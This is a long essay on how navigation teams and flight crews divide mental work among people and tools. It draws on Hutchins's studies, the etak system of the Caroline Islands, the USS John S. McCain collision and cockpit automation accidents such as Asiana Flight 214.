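| 3 minutes | Yards | 101 |
| 2 minutes | Yards | 68 |
| 1 minute | Yards | 34 |
| 6 minutes | Yards | 203 |
| 3 minutes | Meters | 93 |
| 1 minute | Feet | 101 |

A team that switches to two-minute fixes in a narrow channel has to multiply the distance by one and a half before dropping the zeros. With three-minute fixes and a scale in meters, the rule would be off by about 7 percent. The rule also works for feet traveled in one minute, because a yard is three feet.

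Nobody chose the units to make the rule work. The 60 minutes in an hour go back to Babylonian arithmetic, the nautical mile comes from the size of the Earth, and the yard is an English measure of length. Hutchins calls the fit between them serendipitous. Somebody had to notice it, and navies may then have preferred three-minute fixes partly because of the rule. The log line is similarly convenient, but people chose the spacing of its knots so that counting them would give the ship's speed directly.

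With the rule, the navigator can find the speed without writing anything down. He spreads a pair of dividers between two successive fixes, then places one point on the zero of the yard scale and reads the distance at the other. If that point lands on 1500, he drops the last two zeros to get the speed. Hutchins thinks the navigator's hands may take part in the reasoning, since an unusual stretch of the dividers could alert him that the ship has covered an unusual distance. This is plausible for someone who has made the same movement thousands of times, although Hutchins does not test it.

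The rule depends on yards, three-minute fixes and a printed scale, so changing any one of them would create extra work that is easy to overlook. Hutchins (2013) conjectures in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition* that practices in general persist partly because they are connected to other practices. A navy that changed its charts to meters would have to retrain navigators who had never thought of the yard as part of how they calculate speed.

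### Navigating without a chart

Traditional navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia sailed between small islands, out of sight of land, without charts or instruments. *Navigation and Logic on Puluwat Atoll* (Knight, 2020) describes the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin's study of one of these islands. The 73 trips in the study ranged over more than 52,000 square miles, and none had a significant mishap.

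The navigators use the stars as a compass. A star always rises and sets at the same two places on the horizon, and the navigators use such places to mark 32 directions. The most important direction is that of the star Altair. According to *Navigation in the Western Carolines* (2011), a student first learns all the directions and then learns the pairs of opposites, which give the course for the return trip.

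The navigators track the canoe's progress with a system called *etak*. They choose a reference island to one side of the route, usually too far away to see. They picture the canoe as still and the islands as moving, so the reference island slides backward under one star point after another. The canoe should arrive when the island is under the star point that marks its direction from the destination.

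Suppose the destination is 100 miles due north, and the reference island is 50 miles east of the midpoint of the route. At the start, the island lies to the northeast. Halfway there it lies due east, and on arrival it lies to the southeast. If the star points were evenly spaced, the island would move through eight of them during the trip. The first four stages would be about 17, 13, 11 and 10 miles long, and the remaining four would have the same lengths in reverse order. Real star points are less evenly spaced.

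Geometrically, this resembles a fix from two lines, the course and the direction of the reference island. The plotter in San Diego Bay gets a bearing from a visible landmark, but the Micronesian navigator has to infer the reference island's direction from the canoe's speed, heading and elapsed time. WordDisk's encyclopedia entry *Etak (navigation)* cites the anthropologist Alfred Gell, who called the system a way of encoding dead reckoning, the estimation of position from those same quantities. Dead reckoning alone can't correct for an unnoticed current.

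On a traditional canoe, one navigator does most of the work that a Navy team divides among a recorder, a plotter and several others. A navigator with the Polynesian Voyaging Society, which sails from Hawaii, describes keeping track of speed, direction and time in his head for as long as a month. Much of the computation is still done in advance, because earlier navigators worked out the star points, the courses between islands and the choice of reference islands. Students memorize these results and don't use paper.

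The knowledge can therefore disappear within a generation or two if too few students learn the system. Knight describes the tradition as close to dying out not long after Gladwin's study. Levinson (2023) similarly argues in *On Cognitive Artifacts* that a society that loses an instrument, or the idea behind it, can lose the progress that came with it.

A participant in the *One Knot* thread suggests that the Pacific methods only worked in familiar waters, and compares the navigator to a blind person who moves confidently at home but would be lost in a strange house. This is partly true, since the islands and courses have to be learned one at a time. But the method can work in more places than the comparison implies. The Hawaiian navigator credits the star compass he uses, with its Hawaiian names, to Mau Piailug, a master navigator from the Carolines. With its help, crews have sailed some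 2,500 miles to Tahiti, far from the Carolines.

Navigators can therefore find a position without a flat chart or a team on a phone circuit. The Navy uses both because of its history. Navies sent ships to unfamiliar coasts with crews that changed every few years, so they had good reason to write knowledge down in a form any trained newcomer could read. Navigators in the Carolines mostly sailed among islands they knew, so a long apprenticeship probably suited them better.

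People easily mistake their own tools for part of the problem. According to UCSD's course guide, European researchers reached false conclusions about Micronesian navigation because they found it hard to imagine doing the task with different assumptions. In *Sailing the open ocean without instruments*, Hutchins writes that he believes he found an adequate explanation of Micronesian navigation, but can't be sure because he never sailed with the navigators.

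### Preparing the coast

Latour's objection to Hutchins, that some landmarks at Point Loma are there because of the map, also bears on who did the thinking. In Keller and Bazerman, he argues that making the world compatible with a map takes as many steps as the work inside the ship and the sailors' heads. Somebody has to build the light, give it a flash that sailors won't confuse with another, print its symbol on the chart and keep the lamp working.

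He thinks the same organization is behind the ship, the sailors, the landmarks and the sailing instructions, and complains that the book leaves it out. The criticism is fair, because the study begins on the bridge. A bearing taker's job is narrow partly because a lighthouse service has already done the difficult part of identifying the landmark. On an unmarked coast, the same sailor with the same alidade would need much more skill, or more time.

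The preparation is never quite complete, because the coast changes and equipment goes wrong. In 1917, the U.S. Naval Institute advised starting the gyrocompass two and a half hours before sailing and checking it against the sun. If the sun was hidden, the navigator could take bearings on three charted objects and plot them, using the existing chart to test the compass.

### Invention and gradual refinement

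Latour anticipates the objection that a few people like Mercator did the real thinking and that sailors only follow their instructions. He argues that historians of science have found the same pattern among discoverers as Hutchins found among sailors, and that whole communities with their instruments make discoveries. The Mercator chart partly supports him, since it needed Wright's table and many surveys before it was much use at sea. But its central idea, stretching the map equally in both directions, was planned and did not emerge from sailors' small adjustments.

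For most of the inherited tools, one person invented the tool to solve a stated problem, others corrected it, and users then found purposes that the inventor never considered. Hutchins's *Cognitive Artifacts* gives the example of medieval sailors who used the compass card to work out the tides. They could treat its 32 points as a clock, with each point standing for 45 minutes. High tide comes about 50 minutes later each day, so they could move one point around the card for each day since the new moon.

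Suppose high tide at some port comes at three o'clock on the day of the new moon. The sun is in the south at noon, and the sailor takes it to be in the southwest at three, so he remembers "southwest" for that port. Four days later he counts four compass points on, to west, which stands for six o'clock. High tide would actually come at about 6:20. Each point stands for 45 minutes, and the tide comes about 50 minutes later each day. These are close by luck, since instrument makers had arrived at 32 points by halving the circle five times.

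The aviation checklist was created in response to a fatal crash, which Harrison (2025) describes in *How Technology Can Evolve Without Overwhelming Our Brainpower*. In October 1935 Boeing entered a large four-engined bomber in a U.S. Army flying competition. With an experienced test pilot at the controls, it took off, climbed 300 meters, stalled and crashed, killing the pilot and another crew member. The crew had forgotten to release a lock that held the tail's control surfaces in place while the plane was parked. One newspaper called the bomber "too much airplane for one man to fly".

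The Army responded with an index card listing the steps for takeoff, flight and landing. Pilots then flew the bomber 1.8 million miles without an accident. The card stored the order of the steps and reminded pilots to do each one, so they no longer had to rely on memory. We can't tell from the mileage how much of the improvement came from the card, because every pilot who flew the airplane afterward also knew how the first one had crashed.

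Harrison's article is about a 2025 paper by Helena Miton and Joshua Jackson, who study how culture and technology develop together. They argue that a technology can become too complicated for one person to operate. Spreading the mental work among people and tools reduces the load on each person, but the people then have to coordinate. Societies respond with inventions that reduce the load, the effort of coordinating, or both. Examples include the punch cards that stored weaving patterns for the Jacquard loom, overlapping shifts for air traffic controllers, and rules against idle conversation during landings.

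Miton and Jackson think the influence goes both ways. Such inventions appear after a technology has become more complex, as the checklist did, and can also make it more complex. In their account, checklists and quiet cockpits made flying safer, and the better safety record encouraged investment in more advanced airplanes, which then required more ways of dividing the work.

The first half of this argument is easier to support because the order of events is clear for the bomber. To show that checklists enabled later airplanes, a historian would need some idea of what manufacturers would have built without them. Engines, radio and military budgets were improving over the same years and would have encouraged more complex airplanes anyway. Miton says that this sharing of mental work is easy to describe at length but harder to measure in a way that allows comparisons. For the same reason, nobody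 can yet say what percentage of the work behind a fix the surveyors and toolmakers did before the crew came aboard.

### Missing failures

The tools on a modern bridge are the ones that lasted. Sailors and inventors must have tried many others that they soon gave up, and few people record bad ideas that were never adopted. This makes it risky to infer from the surviving tools what makes a division of work succeed.

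Suppose crews try out 1,000 informal arrangements over a few centuries and 2 percent of them last, while planners design 20 arrangements and half of those last. The planners succeeded 25 times as often, but a later researcher who sees only the survivors will find 20 evolved arrangements and 10 designed ones, and may conclude that evolution is the better method. With different numbers of failures, the same 30 survivors could have come from crews who succeeded more often than the planners.

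Features shared by the survivors can mislead in the same way. If every successful navy moves its sailors from taking bearings to plotting, that may be why their teams catch errors. But if the navies that failed also did this, the practice might have made no difference.

How long a practice survives is also a poor measure of its quality. Wrongly spaced log lines were in use for decades. Hutchins notes in *Cognitive Artifacts* that people may resist replacing a technology they already know, because learning takes effort, so a practice can last because everyone has learned it. A good practice can also vanish when young people stop learning it. Puluwat's navigators made dozens of ocean voyages without a significant mishap while their tradition was close to disappearing.

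Accident reports record some failures, such as the *France* and the 1935 bomber, but mostly dramatic ones. They are unlikely to mention a protractor that was merely awkward, or a way of dividing the work that a crew dropped after one afternoon. A researcher who is present while people invent a new routine can record those abandoned attempts as well as the one that lasts.

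## What happened when the ship's gyrocompass failed?

In the mid-1980s, Hutchins was on a ship's bridge with a video camera when an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass as the ship was entering a narrow channel. The sailors could still sight landmarks, but their instruments no longer showed directions from true north. The navigation team had to calculate each true bearing before the plotter could draw a line. It had no settled way to divide the arithmetic, so it had to make up a new routine.

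Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, concluded that parts of this team's new routine, including the division of labor, arose without anybody thinking them up. He uses the incident to question the common assumption that somebody, either an outside designer or the group's own members, plans how a group divides its work. In the introduction to his book, he gives the incident as an example of the processes that "must be the engines of cultural change".

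### From relative bearings to true bearings

Without the gyrocompass, a bearing taker can measure only a relative bearing, the angle clockwise from the ship's bow to the landmark. To turn this into a true bearing, the team needs to know which way the bow is pointing. The magnetic compass at the helm gives a heading, but it needs two corrections: deviation, for the ship's own magnetism, and variation, for the difference between magnetic and true north. The full calculation is:

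true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

Easterly corrections are positive and westerly ones negative. If the total is 360 or more, the navigator subtracts 360.

In a made-up example, the compass heading is 240 degrees, the deviation is 2 degrees east and the variation is 14 degrees east. A landmark lies 95 degrees clockwise from the bow, so its true bearing is 240 + 2 + 14 + 95 = 351 degrees, slightly west of north.

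A fix needs three bearings. Working out each one separately takes three additions per landmark, or nine in all. But the first three terms are the same for every landmark, and their sum, 256, is the ship's true heading. If the team calculates the heading once, it needs two additions for that and one more for each landmark, or five in all.

| Relative bearing | Worked separately | Using the true heading |
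|---|---|---|
| 95 | 240 + 2 + 14 + 95 = 351 | 256 + 95 = 351 |
| 170 | 240 + 2 + 14 + 170 = 426, or 066 | 256 + 170 = 426, or 066 |
| 290 | 240 + 2 + 14 + 290 = 546, or 186 | 256 + 290 = 546, or 186 |

The shortcut's drawback is that a slip in the shared heading makes all three bearings wrong, while a slip in one of the long method's nine separate additions affects only one. If people got one addition in 50 wrong, they would make at least one slip in about 17 percent of fixes with the long method and 10 percent with the short one. With the short method, though, they would get the shared heading wrong in 4 percent of fixes.

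Both methods also assume that the ship holds its heading while the team takes the bearings. The gyrocompass had made this unnecessary by giving true bearings, which don't depend on the ship's heading. The team now has to work from relative bearings, which change when the bow swings. If the bow swings two degrees between one sailor reading the compass and another sighting the tower, the result will be two degrees off, even if everyone reads and adds correctly. Somebody therefore has to read the compass on the mark as well.

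The terms can be added in any order to get the same answer, but the order can greatly affect the amount of work. The standard order, which Hutchins calls the normative computational sequence, goes from compass heading to magnetic heading, then to true heading, then to true bearing. In the example, this gives a magnetic heading of 242, a true heading of 256 and a true bearing of 351. The team can use the true heading again for the next landmark. Adding the variation to the relative bearing first gives 109, which isn't the direction of anything and doesn't help with the next landmark.

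### The team's search

The four numbers came from different places. The compass heading came from the helm, and the deviation from a table posted near the compass. Charts normally show the variation, and the sailors at the sides of the ship had to supply the relative bearings. Before the gyrocompass failed, the plotter had needed only one number per landmark, which arrived by phone.

Hutchins divides the team's response into stages and calls the first "Computational Structure Driven By Data Availability", meaning that what people calculated depended on which numbers they had. This is a natural way to begin, but it can create extra work. If the relative bearing arrives first and the team starts the sum with it, they have to redo the whole sum for the next landmark.

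In the second stage, "mediating structure" emerged. This is Hutchins's term for something that helps a person organize a task, such as a written procedure. A regular order of adding can do the same without paper, because each step reminds the person of the next. In the next stage, "partial modularization", the team began to treat part of the sum as a unit. The team finally reached a stable solution, with the calculation divided between two people.

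The team also tried a calculator, but someone who keys in all four terms for every landmark still does nine additions per fix and has to get all four numbers each time.

Hutchins calls the search "rather chaotic". The team was looking for both a way to do the sum and a way to share it. Four terms can be added in 24 orders. If either of two people can do each of the three additions, there are eight ways to share them, which makes 192 combinations. All of them give the same answer, so the team can't judge an arrangement by whether the bearing is correct. People would notice only that some combinations were slower or harder to keep in mind.

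However, the bearings were wrong. According to Hutchins, the team plotted 38 lines of position, about a dozen fixes' worth, using different versions of a formula that left out deviation. Every navigator knows about deviation, but the term had dropped out of the team's calculations, and rearranging the other three terms could not correct for it.

### The missing three degrees

The first sign of trouble was the size of the triangles on the chart. The plotter complained loudly about them to a co-worker and said he was trying to find which line was off. The team checked the lines and tested at least one possible source of error for each, but found nothing. The plotter was looking for one bad line, but all three were off by the same amount.

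In the earlier example, the landmarks were 2,000 yards to the north, east and southwest of the ship. If the team leaves out a deviation of three degrees east, all three bearings are three degrees too low, and each line misses the ship by about 105 yards. The lines form a right triangle with legs of about 357 yards, compared with 141 and 156 yards when only the bearing to the southwest landmark was three degrees off. Although the shared mistake makes a much bigger triangle, its middle is only about 20 yards from the ship.

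With other landmarks, the same mistake can be invisible. Suppose one landmark is 2,000 yards due north of the ship and two others are 1,414 yards away, to the northwest and northeast, so that the ship and the three landmarks lie on a single circle. If all three bearings are three degrees too low, the lines still meet at a point, which looks to the plotter like a perfect fix but is about 105 yards east of the ship. The lines meet because a shared mistake leaves the angles between the landmarks unchanged, and those angles are the same from other points on that part of the circle.

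So the team was lucky that its triangles were bad and that they got worse, because that led the plotter to look for an explanation. Deviation changes with the ship's heading, so leaving it out may have done less harm before the ship turned southwest. This is a guess, but it would help explain how the team plotted so many lines before finding the omission.

The plotter then began trying lines he had no bearings for. He laid the arm of the hoey roughly along the first line, held it at the landmark with a finger and turned it slightly clockwise, which moved the line into the triangle. He did the same with the second line. Then he said the third bearing aloud, "one two zero", and started to set the arm to 120 on the hoey's scale.

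Before he got there, the plotter put the hoey down and said, "I know what he's doing!" He went to the helm, checked the deviation table and came back saying "add three to everything". A teammate asked whether this was because they were taking relative bearings. The plotter said no, it was because of the southwest heading. He plotted the three lines again with three degrees added to each, and this time they made a small triangle.

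In the illustration, the longest side of the triangle shrinks from about 505 yards to 369 when the plotter corrects the line from the northern landmark, and to 210 when he also corrects the eastern one. Correcting the third line brings all three together at a point. The plotter can therefore see that each correction helps before he knows why. On the circle, the first correction would seem to make the error worse, because it would pull one line away from the other two.

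Hutchins came back to this episode years later, partly because he thought his own book had failed to explain it. In *Robust Embodied Navigation*, he describes a grant from the Santa Fe Institute that let him digitize the old videos and study how the team adapted to disturbances. He hypothesized that the team could adapt partly because of how navigators use their bodies.

Hutchins applies this to the plotter's hand movements. Turning the hoey's arm clockwise moves a line on the chart and gives a larger number on the scale. Hutchins suggests that the plotter still expected a small clockwise turn when he looked at the 120 mark, and that this expectation combined with the mark to form the idea of adding a small number. Hutchins says this part of the account is speculation. The video shows what the plotter did with the hoey, but not what he felt or imagined.

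A simpler explanation is that the plotter reached the idea of deviation by ordinary inference, without any blending of movement and sight. He had just found that two lines both improved when he turned them the same way. Few things could make several bearings too low by the same few degrees, and to a trained navigator an error in the heading is an obvious one. Hutchins is probably still right that handling the tool mattered, because the plotter could see with the hoey a problem that was hard to see in the numbers, where each sum could be added correctly and still be missing a term.

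Hutchins explains in a note why he used the word "discovered" for what the plotter did. "Remembered" would stress that the plotter already knew about deviation, and "noticed" would make the event sound more accidental. "Discovered" fits because the team had been searching for something that would improve its fixes. The plotter only had to discover that the team was not using the whole formula, not the formula itself.

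### Who planned the new arrangement?

The correction for deviation was deliberate. The plotter saw the problem, looked up the figure and said what to add. In the 1991 paper, Hutchins accepts that some of the team's response came from conscious reflection. But his claim is mainly about the division of labor, which he attributes to individuals adapting to "what appear to them as local task demands".

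An invented example shows how that could work. Suppose the recorder does the whole sum for each landmark and keeps asking the plotter for the heading. The plotter gets tired of being interrupted and starts giving the heading with both corrections already added. The recorder then has only one number to add to each relative bearing, so he stops asking for the corrections. After a few fixes, one of them keeps track of the true heading while the other adds relative bearings to it. They have arrived at the five-addition method, although the plotter only wanted fewer interruptions and the recorder less to remember.

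Each person's change alters the other's task. The recorder can simplify his work only because the plotter has changed what he says, and the plotter has a reason to continue because the questions have stopped. A new kind of message between them is enough to change how they divide the work, provided both find the next fix easier. Neither has to compare whole divisions of labor or count the additions each requires.

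Hutchins concludes that the solution was "clearly discovered by the organization itself" before any participant discovered it, and that the participants may have learned it afterward. This could simply mean that the team was already working in the new way before anyone could have described it, which doesn't require the organization to have a mind. A researcher can look for evidence of this sequence in a recording by checking whether anyone proposed the arrangement before the team began to use it.

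People can plan without saying so, however, which makes silence about the division of labor weak evidence that nobody was thinking about it. Hutchins writes that nothing in the calculations before the plotter's insight indicated that the navigators were close to finding the missing term. We know that the plotter had consciously worked something out only because he then announced it. If he had quietly gone to the helm and started giving corrected numbers, the recording might have seemed to show an adjustment that nobody had thought about.

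The routine's gradual development is better evidence for Hutchins's view. Someone who had understood that the heading was the same for all three landmarks would presumably have started using one sum for all three at once. Instead, the team went through a stage in which it had only partly separated the heading from the rest of the calculation. That looks more like people making their own tasks easier than like someone carrying out a plan. But someone could also have had a plan and struggled to get busy colleagues to follow it under pressure.

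Asking the participants as soon as the ship was safe would have helped a little, although people who have just learned a routine can easily believe they intended it. A more informative test would put several trained teams through the same failure in a simulator and stop each team at a different point to ask how its members were dividing the work. If teams regularly used the efficient arrangement before anyone could describe it, Hutchins's claim would be well supported.

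### What a designer could have done

The team already had training, a formula and a deviation table that navigators had prepared on an earlier day. The standard sequence puts the relative bearing last, which leaves the true heading as a separate result. A sailor who half remembered that sequence would have tended toward the efficient grouping even without thinking about efficiency. The arrangement may therefore have come partly from whoever wrote the procedure, as well as from adjustments on the bridge.

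Hutchins says the solution looks like the kind "we would hope designers could produce". A designer might well have produced the same one, because it is easy to see how it saves work once the formula is written down. Designers could also have expected the problem. *Compasses*, a chapter in the 2002 edition of *The American Practical Navigator*, warns that a power cut or mechanical failure in the gyrocompass would instantly make the magnetic compass the primary one on most vessels. Someone could have written a card in advance telling one person to work out the true heading, including deviation, and another to add the relative bearings.

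A designer might have done better. Some bearing instruments have a dial that the user can turn by hand. If the sailor sets the dial so that the ship's true heading lines up with the bow, every bearing read from it is a true bearing, as long as the ship is exactly on that heading at the moment of sighting. In the illustration, the team would do two additions to get 256, set the dial, and read off 351, 066 and 186 with no further addition. The search Hutchins describes was for a better way to do and share the sum, and such a search could easily miss a solution that removes most of the sum. Newer electronic compasses, covered in the 2019 edition of *Compasses*, can apply deviation and variation automatically.

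The way the team found its solution was also risky. It plotted those 38 lines without correcting for deviation while the ship was in or near a narrow channel, where an error of 100 yards can be dangerous. A card would have removed most of this risk if the crew had remembered to use it. But a card helps only with failures that someone has thought of, and the team had to get the ship up the channel with what it had available. Feldman and Rafaeli (2002), who study organizational routines, cite Hutchins's book for the point that people often have to adapt on the spot.

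Other research on organizations supports a more cautious version of Hutchins's argument. *Structural Evolution Through Idiosyncratic Jobs* presents a model in which useful change can happen without clear and consistent goals, but is "definitely not assured". In the model, the outcome depends partly on whether managers pay attention. Formal rules also contribute to evolution, because an organization needs them to keep job activities that have proved useful.

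The navigation team's new division of labor was useful only while the gyrocompass was out of action. With the instrument repaired, the bearing takers could read true bearings again and nobody would need to add anything. The arrangement would become an evolved decomposition in the full sense only if people kept it for the next failure, by writing it down or teaching it to newcomers. Otherwise, another crew that lost its gyrocompass would have to search for a routine again, and might leave out deviation too.

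## What happened when engineers redesigned the bridge and the cockpit?

A ship that loses its gyrocompass today can usually still find its position, because a satellite receiver calculates it without bearings. In the cockpit, a computer has replaced the booklet of speed cards. Engineers planned both changes, so the results are evidence of how well people can design a new division of work.

The engineers inherited a ship's bridge that had changed little since the days of sail, according to the National Academies' *A Primer on Navigation Technologies*, from the mid-1990s. Sailing ships had the bridge at the stern because the rudder was there. Steering engines let the builders of early tankers move it amidships for a better view, but this put some of the crew's quarters above the cargo tanks, where many fires killed sailors. International rules then moved the quarters back to the stern. This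 made crews safer from fire, but officers could no longer see much of the water just ahead of the bow.

### Finding the ship without bearings

A satellite receiver calculates the ship's position from the timing of radio signals, and an electronic chart displays it. Nobody has to choose landmarks, sight them, or report, record and plot the bearings. The ship's symbol on the screen keeps moving with the ship, whereas a navigation team's fix was up to a minute old by the time the conning officer heard it.

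According to the National Academies, an electronic chart offers little improvement over a paper one until someone combines it with other information, such as the ship's position and planned track. In the mid-1990s, satellite positions for civilian users were accurate to about 100 meters (109 yards), roughly the error from misreading a bearing by three degrees at 2,000 yards. Corrections broadcast from shore could reduce the error to between 5 and 10 meters, which a team plotting bearings with a hoey could hardly match. In 2000 the US government stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal, so even uncorrected positions are now much more accurate.

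The redesign therefore did what it was meant to do, but it removed a check. When bearings disagree, their lines form a triangle on the chart, whereas a wrong satellite position appears as the same symbol as a right one. Receivers can compare signals from extra satellites, much as a plotter uses a third line, but this may not expose false signals that agree with one another.

Such signals are a practical problem. In June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, interference disrupted the reported positions of hundreds of ships a day around the Strait of Hormuz, making some ships appear to be on land.

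As of 2026, international rules still require ships to carry a device for taking bearings and officers to be able to fix a position from landmarks. The watchkeeping standards under the STCW convention, which governs seafarers' training, call for frequent fixes in coastal waters, by more than one method whenever circumstances allow. A crew using an electronic chart must also check the ship's position by independent means at appropriate intervals. The rules don't require a visual fix every three minutes, and radar can provide the independent check. Most ships now find their position mainly by satellite and use visual fixes to check it.

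Officers who take bearings only as a check get less practice than the sailors on Hutchins's ship, who took hundreds because they needed them to navigate. Yet these officers may need the skill most when the satellite signal has failed near a busy coast.

### Steering on the USS *John S. McCain*

The US Navy also put the steering and engine controls of some destroyers on touch screens. On August 21, 2017, one of these destroyers, the USS *John S. McCain*, turned into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC* near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published its report in 2019.

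Shortly before the collision, the helmsman was struggling to control both the steering and the speed in a crowded shipping lane. The captain ordered the crew to divide the work, so that the helmsman would keep the steering and a sailor at the next station, the lee helm, would take over the engines.

This was a sensible way to divide the work, but the crew carried it out wrongly. When they transferred the engine controls to the lee helm, they unknowingly transferred the steering too. The helmsman found that the wheel did nothing and reported that the ship had lost steering, but the sailor in the next seat had control of it.

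The transfer also centered the rudder. The helmsman had been holding a little right rudder to keep the ship straight, so the ship began to drift left. The captain ordered the crew to slow the ship. The on-screen throttles for the two propeller shafts were not linked, so when the lee helmsman reduced one, only the left shaft slowed, which turned the ship left more sharply. The tanker struck the ship about three minutes after the helmsman reported the problem.

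The NTSB gave the probable cause as poor oversight by the Navy, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Some of the sailors on watch were on temporary loan from a cruiser with different controls. The NTSB also found that the touch-screen system's design made the errors more likely. The crew was using a backup mode in which a sailor at one station could take over the steering without the agreement of the sailor at the other. A sailor with a pair of levers can feel that one is farther back than the other, but the screen gave no such cue.

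In 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on its destroyers, after crews asked for them in a survey. These should help crews keep the engines matched. They would not have helped the helmsman work out which station had control of the steering, which depends on the transfer procedure, the display and the crew's training.

The accident is evidence against this design, not against planning in general, since the replacement is also planned. But the designers of the touch screens had apparently not realized how much a person can tell from holding a lever, and the Navy learned this partly from the people who used the controls.

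### Speeds on a screen

Newer airliners show airspeed on a vertical strip called a speed tape. The flight computer calculates the approach speeds from the airplane's weight and draws the speed bugs electronically, so the pilots no longer look up the speeds on a card or slide markers around a dial. This removes the risk of swapping two digits while setting a bug. But if one computer supplies both displays, a wrong weight will put the bugs in the wrong place on both.

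Hutchins (1999), in *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, argued that the designers of the tapes had removed a useful feature of round dials without recognizing it. On a round dial, the needle points in a different direction when the airplane is slow, and a pilot can notice this out of the corner of an eye. On the tapes he examined, the current speed stays in the middle while the numbers scroll past it. The tape shows a range of 120 knots, so it runs from 77 to 197 at 137 knots and from 190 to 310 at 250 knots. It looks much the same at both speeds, so the pilot has to read the number.

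Many pilots told Hutchins that they were uncomfortable with the tapes but couldn't easily explain why. His account offers an explanation, though pilots can also dislike a new instrument because they are used to the old one. He mentions a fatal accident linked to loss of speed awareness with a tape, but reports no experiment comparing how quickly pilots notice a low speed on each kind of display.

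Boeing later offered an electronic copy of the round dial that kept the moving needle and labeled the bugs, but speed tapes have become standard on new airliners. The tapes show the trend in speed and the limits near the current speed, so pilots have gained some cues and lost others.

The same electronics produced one of Hutchins's best examples of a planned success. Suppose a controller tells a crew flying at 30,000 feet and covering six miles a minute to cross a point 60 miles ahead at 12,000 feet. In an older cockpit, the pilot has to work out that the airplane will arrive in ten minutes, then divide the 18,000-foot descent by ten to get a rate of 1,800 feet per minute. In newer Boeing cockpits, a green arc on the map shows where the airplane will reach the selected altitude. The pilot sets 12,000 feet and adjusts the descent until the arc falls just short of the point.

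The computer does the division for the pilot, but it isn't given the controller's instruction. Both pilots can see the arc on their own maps, so either can notice if the airplane is going to be late. This design divides the work well and preserves the pilots' shared view.

Other additions made it harder for pilots to follow each other's actions. Captains told the researcher Earl Wiener that they had trouble supervising first officers who were programming the flight computer, because each pilot's keypad is hard to see from the other seat. The redesign also removed a useful sound. In the Boeing 727, a wheel spun noisily whenever the pilot flying adjusted the trim, which balances the airplane, so the other pilot knew about the adjustment without looking.

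### Which part of the airplane is controlling the speed?

Automation also gave pilots the harder problem of keeping track of what it is set to do. An autoflight mode sets the target for the autopilot or autothrottle, such as a speed, heading or path. In *The Integrated Mode Management Interface*, Hutchins counts seven modes for turning the Boeing 747-400, nine for raising or lowering its nose and five for its engines. These make 315 possible combinations (7 × 9 × 5), but only about 60 occur.

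A simple rule explains many of them. If the engines are set to a fixed thrust, the autopilot controls the speed by raising the nose to slow down and lowering it to speed up. If the nose has to follow a path, the autothrottle controls the speed with the engines. So while the automation is doing all the flying, either the autopilot or the autothrottle should be controlling the speed.

Adding thrust during a descent can have opposite effects in different autopilot modes. If the autopilot is adjusting the nose to hold a path, adding thrust makes the airplane descend faster, because it moves along the same slope more quickly. If the autopilot is adjusting the nose to hold a speed, adding thrust slows the descent, because the autopilot raises the nose to stop the airplane from speeding up. A pilot who wants to descend quickly therefore needs to know the mode, which the displays show as a short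 code.

Many crews told Hutchins they did not use these codes as much as they should. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes a Boeing 757 captain whose first officer chose a mode that ignored altitude limits along the approach. While the captain was checking the flight computer, the airplane descended to about 9,400 feet just before a point it had to cross at 10,000 feet or above.

Hutchins saw similar confusion from the cockpit's spare seat. On one departure route from San Diego, the flight computer held an altitude limit that controllers often canceled during the climb. Some crews set the higher altitude in the window in front of them but left the limit in the computer. The airplane leveled off unexpectedly in three of the five departures he watched. In another incident, a first officer pressed the speed button five times and nothing happened, because the mode in use already included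 speed control.

Airlines sometimes responded by avoiding part of the automation. According to Hutchins, United did not teach the computer's vertical navigation functions at its training center, and Southwest put metal covers over two of the mode switches. Pilots made up their own explanations of how the system worked, some good and some probably dangerous. Learmount reported that an international review led by the US Federal Aviation Administration found that pilots "too frequently had limited understanding" of the automation and severely criticized their training.

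The best-known accident of this kind is the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco on July 6, 2013, which the NTSB also investigated. The Boeing 777 was too high on its approach. The pilot flying selected a mode that controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, but the target altitude was set above the airplane, so the automation began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle then went into a mode called HOLD, which leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed.

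The pilot believed the autothrottle was still controlling the speed, so neither he nor the automation was doing so. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD.

At 500 feet the airspeed had just fallen to the target of 137 knots, so a pilot who glanced at it would have been reassured. But the engines were still at idle and the speed was dropping quickly. The crew noticed the low speed at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until the airplane was below 100 feet, which was too late. The speed fell to about 103 knots before the airplane struck a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

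The NTSB's probable cause included the crew's poor monitoring of the speed, the unintended loss of automatic speed control and the delay in abandoning the landing. Its contributing factors included the complexity of the automation and inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training. The NTSB did not blame the speed tape, so the accident supports Hutchins's argument about modes much better than his argument about dials.

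The *McCain*'s helmsman thought nobody could steer the ship, although someone could. Asiana's pilots made the opposite mistake of thinking the automation was controlling their speed when nothing was. In both cases, a small label on a screen showed the correct information.

### A cockpit display based on the theory

Hutchins blamed the confusion on how the automation had accumulated. Manufacturers added an autopilot, an autothrottle, a performance computer and then a full flight computer, each with its own controls and displays. Engineers designed each piece, but the overall arrangement came from what he called "a particular history of innovation". He counted at least ten ways in which a modern cockpit represents the airplane's path, from the controller's words to codes on a screen.

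His group therefore designed a replacement for the 747-400's mode controls. The Integrated Mode Management Interface, or IMMI, was a touch screen with a map in its lower half and a side view of the flight path in its upper half. Hutchins wanted pilots to be able to see each distinction they needed to make:

- An airplane symbol stands for control with the nose, and an engine symbol for control with thrust.
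- A symbol beside the speed tape aims for a speed, and one beside the altitude tape aims for a path.
- Symbols between the tapes take their targets from the flight computer, and those outside them take targets from the crew.
- Green means a mode is working, white that it is waiting to start, blue that the pilot can select it, and amber that it is about to change by itself.

The IMMI screen showed only the modes that the pilot could select at that moment, so a pilot could not keep pressing a speed button that had no effect. On the 747-400, a pilot can press the heading button without knowing which heading is set, and if the heading marker is behind the airplane, the airplane starts an unexpected turn. On the IMMI, the pilot selected the mode by touching the heading marker, and so had to find it first.

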